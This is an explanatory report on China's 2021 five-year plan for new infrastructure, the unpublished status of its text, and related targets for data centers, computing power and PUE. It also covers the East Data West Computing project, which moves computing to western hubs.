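# China's 14th Five-Year Plan for New Infrastructure Construction: Data Centers and Computing

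## What was the plan, and who approved it?

The 14th Five-Year Plan for New Infrastructure Construction (《"十四五"新型基础设施建设规划》) is a Chinese government plan for digital networks, computing facilities and related works from 2021 to 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on 22 September 2021 at an executive meeting, a regular session of the premier and senior ministers. Premier Li Keqiang chaired the meeting. English-language state media call it a plan for New Infrastructure "Development", as Xinhua does in *China formulates plan for new infrastructure to spur domestic demand, economic transformation* (2021). The general 14th Five-Year Plan, the Outline, is a separate document from March 2021 that covers the whole economy.

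Approving such a plan was routine. At the same meeting, ministers discussed how to steady the economy and ordered repairs to unsafe reservoirs, according to the State Council's account. *New plan passed to better meet medical needs* (Wang, 2021) reports that they had adopted a five-year plan for medical insurance a week earlier. The new infrastructure plan is unusual because the government released a summary of the meeting that approved it, but no text of the plan has come to light since.

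### The layers of Chinese planning

A Chinese five-year plan is made up of several plans. The Communist Party's Central Committee first sets the direction in a Proposal, which the government turns into an Outline. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, passed the Outline of the 14th plan in March 2021. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), has 65 articles on subjects ranging from farming to the armed forces. One of them, Article XI, covers infrastructure. The translators remark that the document has relatively few numerical targets for its length.

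Much of the detail is in a second layer of special plans, each covering one subject for the same five years. The digital economy plan, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划*, cites the Outline as its basis in its opening paragraph. In 中国网信网's *中央网络安全和信息化委员会印发《“十四五”国家信息化规划》*, China's internet regulator placed the national informatization plan in the same "national planning system" and called it a guide for regions and ministries. The new infrastructure plan is also one of these special plans.

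Ministries, provinces and even counties have their own plans below the national one. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and much of the data center industry, issued its plan for information and communications on 1 November 2021, with 20 numerical targets and 21 major projects. *政策动态信息参阅* (2021), a policy digest from 南阳理工学院, a college in Henan, reprints the ministry's explanation of the plan, in which MIIT asks local governments and companies to bring their own plans into line with it. Fengdu, a county in Chongqing, has its own new infrastructure plan, *丰都县新型基础设施“十四五”规划*, with a section on data centers.

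Local governments were planning new infrastructure before the State Council approved the national plan. In April 2021, by a reporter's rough count in Economic Information Daily's *Several Government Ministries Plan New Round of Supportive Measures* (2021), nearly 20 provinces and cities had 5G and other new infrastructure projects in their five-year outlines. China Daily's *Shanxi releases infrastructure blueprint for 2021-25* (2021) reports that Shanxi province released its own new infrastructure plan, with 19 tasks and 65 measures, in May 2021. The State Council approved the national plan four months later.

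### From a phrase in 2018 to an official category

"New infrastructure" became a policy term in December 2018 at the Central Economic Work Conference, where the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year. *“新基建”发展白皮书* (温, 陆 and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from CCID, a think tank under MIIT, quotes the conference as applying the phrase to artificial intelligence, the industrial internet (networks that connect factory machines and software) and the internet of things. The white paper also traces the following year, when the phrase was little used. The premier's work report of March 2019 referred to "new-generation information infrastructure", and the December 2019 conference referred to "strategic" and "networked" infrastructure.

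The pandemic changed that. Four high-level meetings discussed the subject between 3 January and 4 March 2020. At the last one, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, called for faster construction of 5G networks and data centers. This was the first mention of data centers in the white paper's timeline.

Commentators immediately compared the idea with the stimulus of 2008, when Beijing put 4 trillion yuan into the economy, much of it through railways and roads. Peng Zhen, a senior vice-president of Inspur, told the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) in *大数据中心有助中国IT业与全球同步进化* (2020) that the new round would not only create demand but also stabilize investment in the short run and shift the economy towards digital industries in the longer run. Inspur makes servers, so Peng was not a neutral party. 温 and colleagues were also enthusiastic, but they warned of a rush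 to build, duplicate projects and a short-lived investment bubble. They wanted private capital to lead, with public money guiding it and filling gaps.

At this stage the concept was still loosely defined. The popular version, which the white paper adopted, had seven fields: 5G, ultra-high-voltage power lines, intercity and urban rail, charging points for electric cars, data centers, artificial intelligence and the industrial internet. Although new infrastructure was supposed to be an alternative to railways and roads, rail was the largest field by the white paper's estimates, with about 4.5 trillion yuan of direct investment up to 2025, against 2.5 trillion for 5G and 1.5 trillion for data centers by 2022.

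On 20 April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gave the term an official meaning. 齐 and 张 (2020), in *新基建*, report its definition: a system of infrastructure, driven by technological innovation and resting on information networks, that provides services such as digital transformation and intelligent upgrading. The examples they list are all digital, and railways and power lines are not among them. The NDRC divided the field into three categories, which the province of Henan later illustrated in its own plan, 河南省发展和改革委员会's *河南省“十四五”新型基础设施建设规划* (2022):

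- Information infrastructure grows out of new digital technology itself. 5G networks are one example, and data centers are another.
- Integrated infrastructure is older infrastructure with digital technology added, such as intelligent transport or smart energy systems.
- Innovation infrastructure supports research and product development. Shanghai's large facilities for photon science, which the city lists among its innovation infrastructure, fit here.

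Local governments adopted the scheme quickly. Chongqing's June 2020 action plan, *重庆市新型基础设施重大项目建设行动方案* (重庆市人民政府, 2020), was organized around the same three categories. 齐 and 张 cite CCID figures that put 2020 investment in the main fields of new infrastructure at about 1 trillion yuan, with roughly 52% going to data centers and 27% to 5G.

English readers can easily miss that "new infrastructure" is a defined category. *New Type Infrastructure* reasonably argues that the phrase is a poor translation, because it could equally mean a new road or airport, and prefers "New Type Infrastructure". State media published the State Council's aims and main measures in English within a day or two of the meeting, so the paper has much weaker grounds for suggesting that they probably blur the term on purpose to hide the program's scale.

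New infrastructure was already an established part of national policy by the time of the Outline. At a press conference covered in *工信部就“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划举行新闻发布会* (齐, 2021), MIIT official Xie Cun recalled that the Party had used its Proposal to call for a systematic layout of new infrastructure and faster work on 5G, the industrial internet and big data centers. In April 2021, Economic Information Daily reported that the NDRC was about to release a dedicated five-year plan and would speed up data center construction. The State Council approved the plan five months later.

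### Data centers and how officials measure them

A data center is one or more buildings full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. In 中国电子报's *构建以新型数据中心为核心的智能算力生态体系* (2021), MIIT describes data centers as the physical carrier for the information systems of every industry. The ministry also introduces the "new-type data center", which has more computing power, better energy efficiency and tighter security than the traditional kind.

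"Intelligent computing" is the official name for computing capacity built for AI. *名词解释*, a glossary from Beijing's city government (北京市人民政府), describes an intelligent computing center as a cluster of servers with GPUs or similar chips, which can do many simple calculations at once. Developers use these centers to train and run AI models. Official usage distinguishes them from supercomputing centers, whose typical uses include climate modeling, oil exploration and defense, according to another glossary, *名词解释* (2024).

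Officials measure computing power in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second. Beijing's glossary equates this with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server processors or two million ordinary laptops.

These computing figures can be meaningfully added or compared only when they use the same numerical precision, meaning the number of bits the machine uses for each number. An AI chip can do far more calculations per second at 16 bits than at 32, so the same hardware yields very different totals. An intelligent computing center opened in Nanjing in July 2021 with a capacity of 8 × 10^17 operations per second, or 0.8 EFLOPS, according to the Economic Daily article in 南阳理工学院's digest. By Beijing's measure, that would equal four Tianhe-2A machines. The figure more likely counts low-precision AI operations,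 though the newspaper did not give the precision.

PUE, short for power usage effectiveness, measures how much electricity a data center spends on things other than computing:

PUE = total electricity use ÷ electricity use of the computing equipment

If a site draws 150 kilowatt-hours and its servers, storage and network equipment use 100 of them, its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.5. Most of the other 50 go to cooling and losses in the power supply. The ideal PUE is 1.0. The Beijing Municipal People's Government (北京市人民政府) sets 1.5 as the usual ceiling for new edge data centers, which are small sites of up to 100 standard racks close to their users. PUE doesn't measure whether the servers are doing useful work or how full the building is. The glossary has a separate measure for fullness, the share of racks in use.

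### Why autumn 2021?

The plan came up at a meeting about the economy. According to the State Council, ministers faced a resurgence of COVID-19 and high bulk commodity prices, and promised to secure electricity and natural gas for the winter. Their general approach was "cross-cyclical adjustment", which roughly means setting policy over several years instead of reacting to the latest quarter.

The new infrastructure plan suited that approach. Its stated purposes were to raise domestic demand, help restructure the economy and make growth more durable. "We should better harness the key role of effective investment," Li said, according to Xinhua. He wanted central budget money and local governments' special-purpose bonds, which pay for specific public projects, to draw in private investment. The meeting also invited foreign investors to help fund and run new infrastructure.

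On the day of the meeting, the Asian Development Bank forecast that China's economy would grow 8.1% in 2021 and 5.5% in 2022, according to Xinhua's digest for investors, 中国经济信息社's *新华每日重点新闻* (2021). The worry was what would sustain growth once the rebound from 2020 faded. The same issue of the digest includes statements from four banks about their lending to Evergrande, the troubled property developer. Property had long been a mainstay of Chinese investment, so its difficulties may have made other kinds of investment more attractive, but that link does not appear in the official accounts of the meeting.

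The other argument for the plan was industrial upgrading. Pu Songtao, a researcher at an MIIT institute, told Economic Daily that the meeting had clearly directed new infrastructure toward the digital economy. In the same article, as digested by Nanyang Institute of Technology, the consultant Yang Fan presented the plan as part of China's move from fast growth to "high-quality" growth. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under MIIT, had estimated in April that new infrastructure would attract about 10.53 trillion yuan over the five years, according to Economic Information Daily. That figure is not the plan's budget but a forecast of investment from all sources, made before the State Council approved the plan.

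### Approval without a public text

Approval at an executive meeting and formal issue are separate steps. After approval, the State Council or a ministry ordinarily issues the plan under a notice with a date and usually a document number, and the public can read it unless the government restricts it. For example, the State Council issued the five-year plan for transport in a circular in January 2022, so State Council's *Modern comprehensive transportation system for 14th Five-Year Plan approved* (2022) could report specific targets, such as high-speed rail for more than 95% of cities with over 500,000 people.

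There is no publicly known NDRC notice issuing the new infrastructure plan, no date or number of issue, and no full text or excerpt. The fullest official account is still the meeting summary, whose measures concern networks, satellites and industrial platforms.

Even so, a text probably reached the provinces. Henan's planners wrote in January 2022 that they had drawn up their plan in line with "the national new infrastructure plan" and the province's own outline. In September 2023, 上海市人民政府's *上海市进一步推进新型基础设施建设行动方案* (2023) cited the "relevant requirements" of the national plan as a basis for Shanghai's next round of construction. Chinese officials cite higher-level documents as a formality, and a province could have worked from the meeting summary alone. But "relevant requirements" would be an odd way to describe a few paragraphs of news copy, so it is more likely that both governments had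 seen the plan or a version of it. If so, the NDRC or the State Council had circulated it inside the government without publishing it. No official reason for withholding the text is on record.

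## What does the public record show about its contents?

Nearly everything officials have disclosed about the plan's contents is in one paragraph of the Chinese meeting summary that Xinhua released on 22 September 2021. Chongqing Daily's *李克强主持国务院常务会议审议通过“十四五”新基建规划* (2021) reprinted the summary in full the next day. The paragraph on new infrastructure is about 400 characters long and comes between one on the economy and one on reservoirs. MIIT's plan for information and communications, which covers only some of the same subjects, is nearly 30,000 characters long by the ministry's own count, according to Nanyang Institute of Technology's digest.

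The Chinese passage contains five numbered instructions, each with the word 要, roughly "must". Xinhua's English report uses "will be" instead, so it reads like a list of the plan's contents. Ministers had just reviewed the plan and presumably based their instructions on it, so the summary is a decent guide to the plan's subjects. It is a poor guide to details because it includes no target, budget or interim deadline for new infrastructure, although the ministers did set a firm end date of 2025 for the reservoir repairs.

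### What ministers asked for

Ministers began with networks. They wanted to expand the national backbone, the trunk lines that link cities, and the metropolitan networks inside each city. Faster trunk lines help little if the city networks are congested. They also wanted faster gigabit fiber. Most of the fiber was already in place. In the digital economy plan, the State Council put the share of fiber users in 2020 at more than 94%. The remaining work was largely to raise speeds to 1,000 megabits per second.

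Ministers asked for large-scale commercial use of mobile networks, which suited the state of 5G at the time. In November 2021, MIIT official Xie Cun said China had more than 1.15 million 5G base stations, over 70% of the world's total, according to 中国电子报. The stations covered the urban area of every prefecture-level city but only 40% of townships.

The information infrastructure list ends with satellites for communications, navigation and remote sensing (observing the Earth from orbit), and the internet of things. A three-year action plan that eight government departments had recently issued has some of the detail on the internet of things that the summary lacks. Economic Daily covered the plan in an article in the Nanyang digest. The departments aimed to have basic internet-of-things infrastructure in the main cities by the end of 2023.

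Ministers called for integrated infrastructure to develop "steadily", a more cautious word than they used for networks. They wanted industrial internet platforms at several levels. MIIT later gave figures for a similar idea in its *“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划* (2021), which called for three general platforms with international influence and 70 for particular industries or regions. Ministers also asked for smart upgrades to transport, logistics, energy and municipal works alongside urbanization, and for more digital technology in farming. They included telemedicine and online education under infrastructure for people's livelihoods.

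The passage on research fits the NDRC's category of innovation infrastructure, though it doesn't use that label. Ministers wanted universities, research institutes and high-tech companies to work together more closely, and promised support for basic technologies that whole industries can share. They also wanted more makerspaces (shared workshops for start-ups). Large scientific facilities, a usual example of innovation infrastructure, do not appear. The remaining items are that China should help write international rules and standards and build a system of security supervision.

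### Who was supposed to pay

The Chinese summary has very little about funding. Ministers encouraged "diverse" investment, including private and overseas capital. It does not mention central budget money or special-purpose bonds for the plan.

Li Keqiang mentioned those two sources of funds in a remark about drawing in private investment, which appears in Xinhua's English report and in *New plan adopted to lift domestic demand* (Wang, 2021). The plan may well include the same funding terms, but the public evidence for them is the premier's comment at a meeting. On timing, Li said to plan ahead where possible but to stay realistic and proceed step by step, which could fit either fast or slow construction.

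No official account gives a figure for total investment or divides it between public and private money. MIIT expected about 1.2 trillion yuan of investment in information and communications infrastructure over the five years. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology forecast 10.53 trillion yuan for new infrastructure as a whole, almost nine times as much. Much of the difference comes from what each body counted.

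### The missing data centers

The terms "data center" (数据中心) and "computing power" (算力) do not appear in the Chinese summary, the State Council's short English account, or the longer reports by Xinhua and Wang.

The plan probably covered data centers, even though the summary does not name them. The summary also omits artificial intelligence and refers to 5G only as "new-generation" mobile networks, although both had been standard examples of new infrastructure since 2020. The Party had named big data centers, alongside 5G and the industrial internet, in the Proposal on which the Outline was based. It would have been strange for the NDRC to omit one of these three fields from a plan for new infrastructure.

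The best evidence would be an official commentary (解读), an explanatory article that Chinese ministries often publish with a plan. No NDRC commentary on this plan has been found, though there may be one among the commission's statements and press conferences from late 2021.

The nearest known NDRC statement concerns a different document, a plan for greener data centers and 5G networks that the commission and three other departments released on 8 December 2021. China Daily's *Green data centers in focus* (2021) reports that the NDRC described the larger goal as green and high-quality development of "new infrastructure". The document's title, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, lists data centers first among its examples of new infrastructure. In the opening, however, officials cite China's carbon policies as their basis, not the five-year plan approved in September. The document is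 good evidence of what the NDRC meant by new infrastructure eleven weeks after that approval, but it is no evidence of what the five-year plan required of data centers.

So the plan very probably covers data centers, and how it treats them is unknown.

### How experts read the meeting

Economic Daily asked several experts that autumn what was new about the policy. Pu Songtao, a researcher at an MIIT institute, saw two tasks, improving existing internet and mobile services and extending networks into space and the internet of things. Pan Helin, who headed a digital economy institute at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, also thought the emphasis was on information networks. He expected more coordination between core and mobile networks, because new applications depend on the speed of the whole system.

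These readings stay close to the meeting summary. The consultant Yang Fan went further and expected a focus on artificial intelligence, the industrial internet and the internet of things. Artificial intelligence is not in the summary, so Yang was either drawing on the general policy debate or guessing. None of the three quoted text or figures from the plan.

The article mentions computing power only in the newspaper's own examples, though a reader who skims it could easily think the State Council had discussed the subject at the meeting. One example is a report by Inspur and the market research firm IDC, which links a one-point rise in their computing power index to growth of 0.33% in the digital economy and 0.18% in GDP. This is a correlation, and richer economies may simply buy more computers. Inspur also sells servers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The other example is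 the new computing center in Nanjing.

### What the related plans contain

The related plans have much of the detail that the meeting summary lacks. Article XI of the Outline, published six months before the meeting, contains a very similar list, including satellites for communications, navigation and remote sensing, and digital upgrades to transport, energy and municipal works. In the same article, the government also called for a nationally integrated system of big data centers. Ministers left this out in September, at least in the version for the press.

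MIIT's plan is the most useful of the related plans for data centers, because the ministry published a table of 20 indicators with a 2020 baseline for almost every one. These are the main ones for computing, 5G and fiber:

| Indicator | 2020 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of data centers | 90 EFLOPS | 300 EFLOPS |
| PUE of new large and very large data centers | 1.4 | below 1.3 |
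| 5G base stations per 10,000 people | 5 | 26 |
| 5G user rate | 15% | 56% |
| Administrative villages with 5G | 0% | 80% |
| Fiber network ports of 10 gigabits or faster | 3.2 million | 12 million |
| Gigabit broadband subscribers | 6.4 million | 60 million |

MIIT labelled every target in this table, including the 300 EFLOPS target, "anticipatory" (预期性). In Chinese planning, that means the government expects and encourages the result, mostly through the market, but officials have no formal duty to deliver it. Officials do have a duty to meet "binding" (约束性) targets, but only two of the ministry's 20 indicators are binding. They measure customer satisfaction with telecom services and how promptly internet companies handle complaints.

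The ministry also encouraged building data centers for "hot" data, which users need often and quickly, near the largest cities. It wanted large data centers for "cold" data, which people seldom open, in places with plentiful energy, a suitable climate and few natural disasters. Direct network links would connect clusters of data centers with each other and with major cities. The ministry recommended liquid cooling and more renewable energy for new large sites, and it wanted operators of small, inefficient data centers to renovate them.

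MIIT's plan overlaps with the unpublished plan, but neither is a summary of the other. MIIT's commentary, which the Nanyang digest reprints, partly explains the overlap. The ministry started from the NDRC's three categories and took information infrastructure and the digital part of integrated infrastructure as its own share. It called this share "new digital infrastructure" and put data and computing facilities at the core. That leaves out innovation infrastructure. MIIT's plan also contains much that is not infrastructure, such as market supervision and the management of telephone numbers.

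Two other related plans are even broader. The State Council's digital economy plan covers industry, trade and public services as well as networks, and starts from a 2020 baseline in which core digital industries made up 7.8% of GDP. The national informatization plan followed in December 2021, with its own development goals and priorities. In the openings of their plans, the State Council and MIIT each named the Outline as the basis. Neither cited the unpublished new infrastructure plan there, although ministers had approved it only weeks or months earlier. This may be just protocol, since the Outline ranks higher.

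### Where does the 300 EFLOPS target come from?

The computing capacity target of 300 EFLOPS appears in MIIT's plan of 1 November 2021, which came less than six weeks after the State Council meeting. Because the two plans are related, readers could easily attribute the figure to the unpublished one. The Outline mentions data centers but gives no national total for computing capacity, and the September meeting summary mentions neither.

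MIIT's arithmetic is simple. The ministry started from 90 EFLOPS in 2020 and assumed growth of 27% a year:

90 × 1.27⁵ ≈ 297 EFLOPS

The target is equivalent to about 600 million ordinary laptops by the measure in Beijing's glossary. But MIIT's table doesn't specify a numerical precision, so it is unclear how the ministry meant to add the capacity of AI chips to that of ordinary processors.

MIIT and other departments, including the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, later set annual computing targets for 2023 to 2025 in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. On 7 September 2026, MIIT issued its next five-year plan for information and communications. CCTV News (2026), in *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署*, reports a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. This is not directly comparable with the earlier target of 300, because it covers only intelligent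 computing, while the earlier one covered data centers in general. The power efficiency targets are easier to compare, since MIIT wants new large sites to have a PUE below 1.2 by 2030, and the earlier plan called for below 1.3.

MIIT therefore led or wrote each of the documents in this series. It could still have taken the 300 EFLOPS figure from the State Council's plan, if the NDRC put it there and MIIT copied it after the approval. MIIT may equally have worked out the figure itself and supplied it to the NDRC during drafting, since ministries normally consult each other on plans that overlap. Or the State Council's plan may have no computing target. The published documents are consistent with all three possibilities. The short gap between the two plans does little to distinguish between them, because MIIT must have been drafting a document of that length well before September.

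It is safest to call this "MIIT's target for 2025". The same caution applies to the PUE target and the ministry's figures for 5G and fiber. Some of these may also be in the unpublished plan, but only its text or a statement from the State Council or the NDRC could confirm that.

### Are provincial plans better evidence?

Provincial governments wrote plans with almost the same title as the national one, and these discuss data centers. Sichuan's *四川省“十四五”新型基础设施建设规划*, for example, has a section on building a coordinated data center system, in a chapter on information infrastructure. Such plans may differ from the national text.

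The dates of the local plans limit what they can show about the national plan. Sichuan's seems to have gone online on 22 September 2021, the day of the State Council meeting, so its planners cannot have worked from the approved version. Chongqing's plan, *重庆市新型基础设施“十四五”发展规划（2021-2025年）*, appears to date from August, and Shanxi released its own in May. Local officials may have seen a draft of the national plan, and the NDRC may have borrowed from their plans. The local plans are still useful as evidence of what planners across China thought belonged under new infrastructure. Chongqing's planners clearly included data centers, since the city had room for 119,000 racks and 450,000 servers by the end of the previous five-year period.

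Henan's plan of January 2022 is a more promising source, because the province's planners issued it after the national plan was approved and cited that plan. Its opening definition of new infrastructure resembles the State Council's language, but Henan's planners could have written it without seeing the national plan. The whole definition appears word for word in Chongqing's action plan of June 2020, issued two months after the NDRC published its official definition of the term.

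Such shared wording is weak evidence, because officials had been copying the same definition for more than a year. A number or unusual phrase would be better evidence if several provinces adopted it after September 2021 and it did not appear in the Outline, MIIT's plan or the NDRC's 2020 definition.

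## How is the plan linked to East Data West Computing?

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a national project to move computing work from China's eastern cities to data centers in the west. The NDRC and three other departments named the project and chose eight regions for it in May 2021, in the hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021). The State Council didn't approve the new infrastructure plan until September 2021, so that plan doesn't appear to have led to the project, although the project's full launch came later, in February 2022.

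### Why move computing west?

Most Chinese data centers were in the east, close to their users. In Xinhua's *China approves mega project for greater computing power, digital future* (2022), NDRC official Sun Wei explains that shortages of land and energy there threatened further growth, while the west had plenty of renewable power. Sun compares East Data West Computing with the program that sends western electricity east. The two are partly substitutes, since a company can either bring power to its servers or put the servers near the power and send the data by fiber.

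China's State Grid Energy Research Institute estimated that data centers used more than 200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, or 2.7% of the country's electricity, according to China Daily. It expected them to use more than 400 billion by 2030.

Officials also wanted to fill the west's existing data centers. Gui'an, a development zone in Guizhou province, already had eight large ones, built for 13.17 billion yuan, when the province announced its hub in *Guizhou plans for data center cluster in Guian* (2021). But in December 2021 the NDRC put the utilization of western data centers at 30%. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, told 杨 and 何 in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (2022) that reducing vacancy there was one of the project's starting points.

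Wang also pointed out that when a company moves its servers from an eastern city to Gansu, some output and tax revenue may move too, which gives the eastern city a reason to resist. Wang proposed that the cities share both the output and the tax revenue.

### Which work can move?

The main technical limit is network delay, the time data takes to travel between the user and the server. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a 1,500-kilometer route adds at least 7.5 milliseconds each way. Switching equipment and indirect routes add more.

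In the hub plan, the four departments sorted work by how much delay it can tolerate:

- Data centers inside cities should handle work that needs a one-way delay of no more than about 10 milliseconds. Examples are high-frequency trading, virtual reality, connected vehicles and smart factories.
- Data center clusters outside the city centers should keep the delay within about 20 milliseconds. That is enough for telemedicine, video calls, the industrial internet and AI inference, which means running a finished model.
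- The western clusters should give priority to work that nobody is waiting for, such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup.

AI training is not on any of these lists, which date from 18 months before ChatGPT's release. Much of it fits the western group well, because a training run can last for weeks and the chips have to be close to each other but not to the developer. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) included AI training in the eastern demand that Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang were serving.

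Splitting a program between east and west is harder than moving all of it. If a server in Shanghai queries a western database 100 times in a row, with a delay of 10 milliseconds each way, the user waits two extra seconds. So a company would usually have to move the program and its database together, or leave both where they are.

### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A national computing hub is a region, and a data center cluster is a site inside it. The government approves the hubs and sets standards for the clusters, while companies build and run most of the data centers.

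| Hub | Data center clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone; Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The first four hubs have many users and strong demand. They are meant to expand computing without running short of land, water and power, partly by moving data centers out of the largest cities, as China Daily (2022) reported. Chengdu and Chongqing are in southwestern China, but the departments put them in this group because of their demand. The other four hubs have renewable energy and suitable climates, and take non-urgent work from the whole country. In the hub plan, the departments initially allowed up to two clusters in each of the first four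 hubs and one in each of the others.

Eastern cities were still meant to keep some computing. *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）* proposed closing outdated data centers and merging scattered ones, but also building new centers for AI. It called for dividing functions among Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei.

Because the hubs are of little use to each other without good links, the departments called for fast networks between clusters, and between clusters and major cities, with more direct routes for data. They also wanted lower fees for long-distance transmission and software that could schedule work across different data centers. Together these make up the computing power network. Provinces outside the eight hubs could still build moderately sized data centers for local needs, and the departments left open the possibility of adding hubs later.

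### What does a western site save?

A rough calculation shows why a company might move. A year's electricity bill is:

cost = computing load × hours × PUE × price per kilowatt-hour

The example is a data center with 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, the smallest that Chinese officials class as "large". At full load its computing equipment draws 7.5 megawatts, or 65.7 million kilowatt-hours a year. Xinhua reports a 2026 price of about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour for green electricity in Inner Mongolia, where it says outside air can cool data centers for nearly ten months a year. The example uses a PUE of 1.25, the official 2025 target for the average of new large sites in the hubs, and assumes an eastern price of 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour for illustration.

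| Site | PUE | Price (yuan/kWh) | Annual electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 1.25 | 0.35 | 28.7 million yuan |
| East, efficient building | 1.25 | 0.65 | 53.4 million yuan |
| East, older building | 1.5 | 0.65 | 64.1 million yuan |

Moving from the older eastern building saves about 35 million yuan a year. Roughly 25 million of that comes from cheaper power and 11 million from the lower PUE, so on these assumptions the power price matters more than the climate. An eastern operator could save the same 11 million by renovating. The savings from a move also have to cover the costs of data transmission and the move itself.

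Delay is a small obstacle if the users are in Beijing. Xinhua gives a maximum of 5 milliseconds from Inner Mongolia to the capital, which is within even the 10-millisecond limit for city data centers. Huailai, a county in the Zhangjiakou cluster, is 50 kilometers from Beijing's Zhongguancun technology park. Its officials advertise a delay of under 4 milliseconds and a PUE below 1.2 in *抢抓京津冀协同发展等机遇 河北怀来推进大数据产业发展* (2022). If these promotional figures are right, Huailai's delay is only about a millisecond shorter than Inner Mongolia's. Shanghai is more than three times as far from the Inner Mongolian cluster as Beijing is, so the choice is harder for a company with users there.

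### How the green plan steered construction

The green data center plan of 8 December 2021 gave companies reasons to build in the locations the government had chosen in the hub plan. In it, the NDRC and three other departments wrote that new large and very large data centers should in principle go inside the hubs' clusters. They also barred local governments, in principle, from offering land or tax incentives for new data centers outside the hubs. Projects inside the clusters could get help with energy quotas, the limits on how much energy a region may use, and those that did well at East Data West Computing would get priority.

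The departments also set efficiency rules. New large data centers had to have a PUE of no more than 1.3, and the average for new ones in the hubs was to fall below 1.25 by 2025. Operators would gradually have to renovate data centers with a PUE above 1.5. Local officials had to register every data center with more than 100 standard racks and report each year on its size, energy use and share of racks in use.

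The departments also wanted the utilization rate of western data centers to rise from 30% to more than 50% by 2025. They refused to support new clusters or large data centers in any area where less than half the racks were in use at sites that had been running for over a year. Because the western average was 30%, this rule could have blocked construction that the project was meant to encourage. Its effect depended on how large an "area" was. Gansu's government applied the test to each city and prefecture separately in *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022), so empty racks elsewhere in the province would not count against Qingyang.

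Gansu also directed all new large data centers to Qingyang until 2025 and told its cities and counties not to offer incentives for sites elsewhere. Inner Mongolia still had a similar rule in 2024. In *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), its government withheld support from large projects outside the Horinger cluster and promised users inside it cheap electricity, at least 80% of it from green sources.

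### The first investment figures

*China plans major hike in big data investment* (Ouyang, 2022), a China Daily article, reports on a news conference Sun Wei gave about the project on 15 April 2022. According to the NDRC, companies had started 25 new projects in the ten clusters since the start of the year, "driving" a total investment of over 190 billion yuan. Investment in the western regions had grown sixfold over the previous year, though Ouyang doesn't give the yuan amount for either year. Sun also forecast that investment in big data centers would grow by more than 20% a year through 2025, with a cumulative 3 trillion yuan in related fields.

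The 190 billion yuan is probably not money companies had already spent. It averages 7.6 billion per project, and Qingyang's projects were far smaller. 杨 and 何 report that the city started seven in the first half of 2022, with a planned total of 1.976 billion yuan, or about 280 million each. They also put the cost of the first phase of China Telecom's data center there at 447 million yuan, with the first racks due 18 months after construction began. The NDRC's total may include later phases, or spending on related industries such as power and telecoms.

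The February approvals also cannot explain all 25 projects. Companies need time to find land, power and financing for a data center, so they must have planned many of the projects before the final hubs were approved.

### What came first?

The main steps, in order, were:

- **28 December 2020:** The NDRC and three other departments announced a guideline on a national integrated system of big data centers. Ouyang (2020), in *Norms to spur big data collaborations*, described it as part of efforts to speed up China's "new infrastructure" plan. This must mean the general policy, because the State Council did not approve the five-year plan until nine months later.
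- **March 2021:** The government called for the same system in the Outline.
- **24 May 2021:** The departments adopted the hub plan and published it two days later, according to 劉 (2021), a researcher at Japan's Mizuho group. They listed all eight hubs and called for faster work on East Data West Computing.
- **22 September 2021:** The State Council approved the new infrastructure plan.
- **8 December 2021:** The NDRC released the green data center plan.
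- **Late 2021:** Guizhou and Gansu received approval to start building their hubs. Yan and Ma (2025), in *Qingyang makes strides in national data center cluster*, name the NDRC and three other ministries as the approving bodies for Gansu.
- **16 February 2022:** The NDRC announced the approval of the other group of hubs, the four with the most users, in four separate statements, as Fan (2022), in *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*, reported. A day later Xinhua described the national layout as complete, with eight hubs and ten clusters.

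Some accounts don't clearly distinguish choosing a hub from approving its construction. The departments adopted the hub plan on 24 May 2021, but Huanqiu's *打通“数”动脉 “算”出新机遇* gives that as the date of Guizhou's approval. The same article says East Data West Computing was first proposed in the hub plan.

### Did the plan create the project?

The new infrastructure plan did not create East Data West Computing. The project already had its name, regions and division of labor four months before the State Council meeting. The departments cited the December 2020 guideline as their basis in the opening of the hub plan.

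A weaker claim is that the State Council's approval turned a ministry-level idea into a national program. The hub plan gives this some support, because one passage mentions only "demonstration" projects for East Data West Computing. But the four departments had also told the regions to draw up construction plans and submit them for review. The approvals that winter were the next step in that procedure and would have made sense without a new decision in September. The State Council's support may have sped up the approvals, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

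The later documents don't cite the plan either. The green data center plan cites China's carbon policies. Neither Fan nor Xinhua names the September plan as a basis for the February approvals, but news reports often leave out such details, and the NDRC's approval letters could cite the plan. Gansu's government referred in August 2022 to central decisions on "strengthening new infrastructure construction", which is too general to identify one document. Officials could have named the plan, as Henan's planners did in January 2022.

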